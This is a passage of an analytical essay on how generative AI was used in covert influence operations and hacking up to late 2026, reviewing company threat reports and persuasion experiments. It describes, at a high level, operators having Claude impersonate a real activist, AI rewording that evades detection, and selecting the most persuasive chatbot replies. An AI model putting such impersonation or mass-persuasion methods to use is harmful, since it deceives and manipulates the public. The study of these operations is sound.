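| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator linked to the Wagner Group's influence branch | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Four |
| Six continents | A French advertising agency, for unidentified clients | Writing and rewriting articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
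| Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul | Building software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, translations, broadcast text | Not given |
| Iran and abroad | People working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | Three |
| Rural Bangladesh | One person favouring the Awami League, with no proof of the party's involvement | Invented news in fixed batches | Three |
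| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition movement, the MEK | Impersonating an activist, profiling people inside Iran | Two |
| Kenya | One unidentified local operator | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and United Nations investigators | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for others to deliver, files on politicians and journalists | Three |

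Several operators used Claude for office work as well as for writing posts. The coordinator in the Central African Republic used it to draw up contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. He or she also had it score staff members' articles and advise on which staff to keep. The Iranian institutions had it write manuals and plan campaigns. Outsiders who study fake accounts would have almost no chance of discovering this work, which is the best reason to take company records seriously.

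The French agency's operation shows how easy it had become to publish in volume. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. On this evidence, Cantos and colleagues were right about scale and languages, though most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable response from real people.

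Anthropic applied its categories inconsistently. It put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it used several platforms without spreading to real communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it said it had no evidence of a wider audience. By the reasoning it applied to the Malaysian operation, the Bangladeshi one should also be in Category Two. The ratings are reasonable as rough labels, but it would be unwise to average them or look for a trend.

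OpenAI also reported smaller cases in 2026. In August it banned accounts behind a Russian operation that combined AI-written posts with a fake index of countries' "sovereignty", according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. In June it described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One blamed American data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put this activity in Category One. The first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It used ChatGPT to write comments, polish work reports and write code for managing accounts.

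OpenAI also had an obvious conflict of interest in the June report, which described covert criticism of the company and of data centres, because it depends on new ones being built. OpenAI did say that the campaigns exploited concerns people already had and found hardly any audience. But it chooses which operations to expose, and it may pay particular attention to those aimed at its own business.

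OpenAI described at least nine influence operations during 2026, including at least four in its February report. Anthropic described the same number. Adding the two figures may well count some of the same people twice, because Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on ChatGPT. The figures also depend on how many investigators each company employs and what it chooses to publish, as well as on what propagandists do.

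### How hackers overtook propagandists

In 2023 propagandists were ahead of hackers in using AI, but by late 2026 the companies were reporting a larger change in hacking than in propaganda. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, whereas a year or two earlier it might only have answered the attacker's questions.

One criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group that used AI throughout its operations targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic added that people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, and that a human had directed every step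 of several of the worst break-ins. More autonomy made attacks faster and cheaper but did not necessarily make each one more harmful.

Propagandists also automated their work. The operator in Bangladesh had one program that requested invented stories in batches and another that could schedule videos a month ahead. The group linked to the MEK had Claude read roughly 8,400 of a real activist's posts, then imitate him in live political conversations with his contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. This goes well beyond putting a GAN portrait on a fake profile, and is arguably a new capability, since few organisations could afford to have a person study each target so closely.

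Part of the contrast may arise because investigators can see the results of break-ins more easily than those of propaganda. A break-in has a victim and missing data, and Google learns about many break-ins through Mandiant's clients. Propaganda succeeds by changing what people believe, which leaves no comparable trace, so an advance in propaganda could take longer to show up in these reports.

But there is also a plausible reason why the difference could be real. Much of the work in an intrusion is technical, and an AI agent that does it well gets the attacker closer to the goal. Propaganda networks, however, were seldom limited by how much they could write. DRAGONBRIDGE never lacked posts, and using an LLM to write ten times as many does not bring in readers. In Anthropic's cases, the material reached the most real people when state media distributed it on radio and television channels that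 already had audiences before AI was used.

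## Whether AI-made propaganda reaches and persuades people

Cantos and colleagues saw no significant engagement with DRAGONBRIDGE's AI images. They also suggested that very realistic AI content "may have a stronger persuasive effect" than older fakes on the people who see it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used the political scientist John Zaller's terms to explain that a voter first "receives" a message and then may "accept" it. Roughly, a campaign's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average effect on each. For example, a hypothetical post that convinces 10% of 200 viewers wins over 20 people, while one that convinces 0.1% of a million viewers wins over 1,000. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argued that reach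 usually matters more in practice. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

### Views and reposts

Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, reported that 80% of the more than 57,000 DRAGONBRIDGE YouTube channels Google took down in 2023 had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos taken down, over 65% had fewer than 100 views and 30% had none. Almost all the engagement came from other DRAGONBRIDGE accounts.

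Those numbers are very poor for a propaganda campaign, but they are limited evidence of its reach. A few popular videos can account for most of a network's real audience, so a count of real viewers would be more informative than the share of videos that failed. Google was also removing channels as it found them, so some videos had little time to gather views. And the figures cover all of DRAGONBRIDGE's videos, whether or not they were made with AI, and most had no political message.

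DRAGONBRIDGE's effort before Taiwan's election of 13 January 2024 is a better test of AI propaganda. In the days before the vote, it posted thousands of videos and comments on YouTube promoting a false "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. AI newsreaders, some realistic at first glance and others obviously animated, presented the material in synthetic voices. The operators also posted links under real users' videos and pushed the story on X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. Butler called it the largest DRAGONBRIDGE campaign using generative AI that Google had seen, and reported practically no engagement from real users. The Taiwanese press covered the campaign but noted that few people had watched the videos.

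In September 2023, Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* had seemed to say something quite different about Chinese propaganda. It said AI pictures from suspected Chinese accounts had "already drawn higher levels of engagement from authentic social media users" than the "awkward visual content" of earlier campaigns. Real people reposted them more often, the report said, despite flaws such as extra fingers. One picture, described in Axios' *China has started using AI in influence operations, Microsoft says* (2023), showed the Statue of Liberty holding a rifle, with the caption "The Goddess of Violence". CNN's Lyngaas pointed out in *Suspected Chinese operatives using AI generated images to spread disinformation* that Microsoft gave no figures.

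The two companies' findings are compatible. If an old picture got two reposts and a new one got ten, engagement would be higher, as Microsoft said, but still insignificant, as Google said. The companies may also have been looking at different accounts. Google's figures are for YouTube, but Butler added that a small subset of DRAGONBRIDGE accounts had done better with seemingly real users, mainly on X. The people running those accounts posed as Americans, posted AI images, copied posts from real users and joined "follow trains" to pick up unwitting followers. Microsoft may have been describing some of these accounts, although neither company said so.

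Even so, it is unclear how much the AI images contributed. The accounts on X differed from the rest of the network in several ways, and a convincing American persona may have mattered more than the images. Microsoft also described more than 230 employees and affiliates of Chinese state media who posed as independent influencers and had a combined following of at least 103 million. Microsoft attributed their success to recruitment, training, funding and local knowledge, and did not mention AI.

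AI-written propaganda can reach more people if it gets past an editor. The Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got some of their articles into small and medium-sized news outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the text "looked and felt and read authentic", according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

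### DCWeekly before and after AI

Linvill also worked on the most detailed study of how AI affected a working propaganda outlet. The outlet, DCWeekly.org, posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. At first its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Around 20 September 2023, about five weeks after Mandiant's report, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one stating that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, in line with the context provided.

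In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Its daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. The operators had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before those months as their baseline. A comparison with the two slow months would have shown a larger increase.

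The rise in output is a little odd, since rewriting an article is no quicker than copying it. According to the leaked notes, the operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to use. Automating that choice would save a lot of time, so it may have raised output as much as the automated writing did.

To measure breadth, the researchers used a topic model, which estimates what share of an article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has only one topic and rises as the article spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of a little over half. But this average measures how mixed the individual articles are, so a site that covered all 28 topics, with one topic per article, would score zero.

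The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. Before the switch, the operators depended on a few highly partisan sites with the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a mainstream or Russian report and have the model translate it or add the slant. Articles also covered guns and crime more in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for mentions of Ukraine and Israel.

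The researchers then surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles from each period, all about the war in Ukraine. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more without an obvious loss of quality. It did not make the articles more persuasive, but the comparison was demanding because the older articles were copied from outlets that had written them for their own readers.

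The survey is sound evidence about those 20 articles, but the before-and-after comparison of output is weaker. The operators changed their sources and how they chose stories at about the same time as they adopted AI. They may also have hired staff or received more money, and Hamas attacked Israel 17 days later, which gave news sites more to publish. The researchers had only this site, so they could not compare its output with that of a similar site that never adopted AI. They acknowledged that they could not rule out other changes inside the operation.

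Wack and colleagues measured what the site produced and how survey respondents reacted, so it is unclear how many people read the AI articles outside the survey. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of the operation's stories, a false claim that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. But the researchers described such stories as carefully crafted, and thought the rewritten articles mainly served to make the site look real. Cantos and colleagues had foreseen that use when they wrote about AI-made filler for invented people.

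### Experiments with written propaganda

Cantos and colleagues wrote about a stronger persuasive effect from fakes such as a recording in a cloned voice. The main experiments since then have used text, so they test a related claim and not quite the original one.

The first study is now mostly of historical interest. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. One original claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Of the people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of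 those who read the original.

A little human help closed the gap between the GPT-3 articles and the original propaganda. When the researchers removed the two of 18 GPT-3 articles that failed to make the intended point, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original. When they also improved the instructions and counted only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates how well the method works, because they used the survey results to identify the best articles, and a propagandist would have to run a survey too or guess which were best.

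Later models became better at sounding human. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, ran experiments with 2,340 people in Britain. For most of the models released since 2022, participants failed to identify election disinformation as AI-written more than half the time. This helps people who run fake accounts, but a post that passes as human may not persuade anyone.

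DRAGONBRIDGE habitually posted the same comment from hundreds of accounts. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested AI rewording as a possible improvement on this tactic. They had GPT-3.5 reword copied messages from two American campaigns, one about the supposedly stolen 2020 election and the other about a supposed covid-19 plot, then showed 1,200 people copied posts, reworded posts or control posts.

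Neither the copied nor the reworded posts significantly raised belief in the claims overall. Compared with the control group, people who saw reworded posts thought that more of the public agreed with the false story. The copied posts had a smaller effect that was not significant. The experiment does not establish that rewording works better, because the difference between the two effects was also not significant. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, reworded posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

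Rewording had a clearer advantage in avoiding detection, as software for spotting AI text did badly on the reworded posts. For a network whose accounts keep disappearing, staying online longer may matter more than any gain in persuasiveness.

### Experiments with chatbots

The strongest results come from conversations, in which the AI can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

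The models were most persuasive when their replies included many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. But the inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised a small open-weight model's effect on opinion from about 6 percentage points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

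Newer models also beat campaign advertisements. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 and 3.7 about as persuasive as ads and other videos. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested later models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with the models raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video ad. However, the ad lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. This was the only issue on which the researchers compared the two directly. A technical fault left the minimum wage ad blank, so they used a figure from the earlier study.

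People can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models talk with people in Britain about real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, participants had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate site. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

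The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The chatbot mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while it mostly increased signing among those who already did. This matters for propaganda because a campaign may only want to stir up people who agree with it. DRAGONBRIDGE, for example, once tried to get Americans to join street protests. But attending a protest takes far more effort than signing a petition, so the same conversation might have much less effect on whether people attend.

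### What paid surveys leave out

In these experiments, researchers recruited people, showed them the message and asked for their response soon afterwards. Outside an experiment, a person can scroll past, read a rebuttal, notice that the account has no followers or never see the post because the platform has deleted it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 specialists how much of a video ad's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

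They also advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Nearly $200 of ads produced 55 conversations. In a second attempt, they offered people $1 to take part, and 73 of the 8,253 users who saw that ad (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Using these trials and a survey panel, the researchers estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional ads. The comparison favors the chatbot because they assumed that all of its effect would survive in real life, but only 1% of the ads' survey effect, the lowest answer any specialist gave. If the ads kept 14% of their effect, the specialists' median answer, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

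Surveys can also underestimate how persuasive propaganda is. Most of these experiments tested one article or one conversation, and Goldstein and colleagues noted that a propagandist could use AI to show people many articles making the same point. A person might also come to trust a chatbot over months of use. The operation in company records that most resembles these experiments is one in which people linked to the MEK had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations. They didn't have to find an audience because they impersonated someone the targets already knew. That method would be hard to use on a whole electorate, but it may work well on a few hundred dissidents.

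### Elections

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 American presidential election "was supposed to be" the first AI election. Microsoft's account of that year's election in Taiwan agrees with Google's. *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) describes the Taiwanese election as the first time Microsoft's analysts had seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. On polling day, DRAGONBRIDGE posted what was probably a fake recording of Terry Gou, the owner of Foxconn, endorsing a candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier and had made no such statement. YouTube removed the recording before it reached a wider audience.

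Microsoft found "little evidence" that China's AI content had swayed opinion in the United States and elsewhere, and thought the content unlikely to affect election results. But Microsoft published this assessment in April 2024, before most of that year's US campaigning, and reported no measurements of what voters believed. The assessment is a reasonable judgement by people who watched the accounts, but it is not an audit of AI's role in that year's elections.

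By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using generative AI themselves. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it to voters. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the ads, often to show opponents beside divisive Democrats.

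These ads were not covert propaganda, and the campaigns had paid for their audience. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, described their impact as "yet to be seen". Counting the ads cannot show whether they changed any votes, since a campaign that pays for an AI ad would probably have paid for a conventional one otherwise. It would be more useful to compare the effects of AI ads and conventional ads on similar voters.
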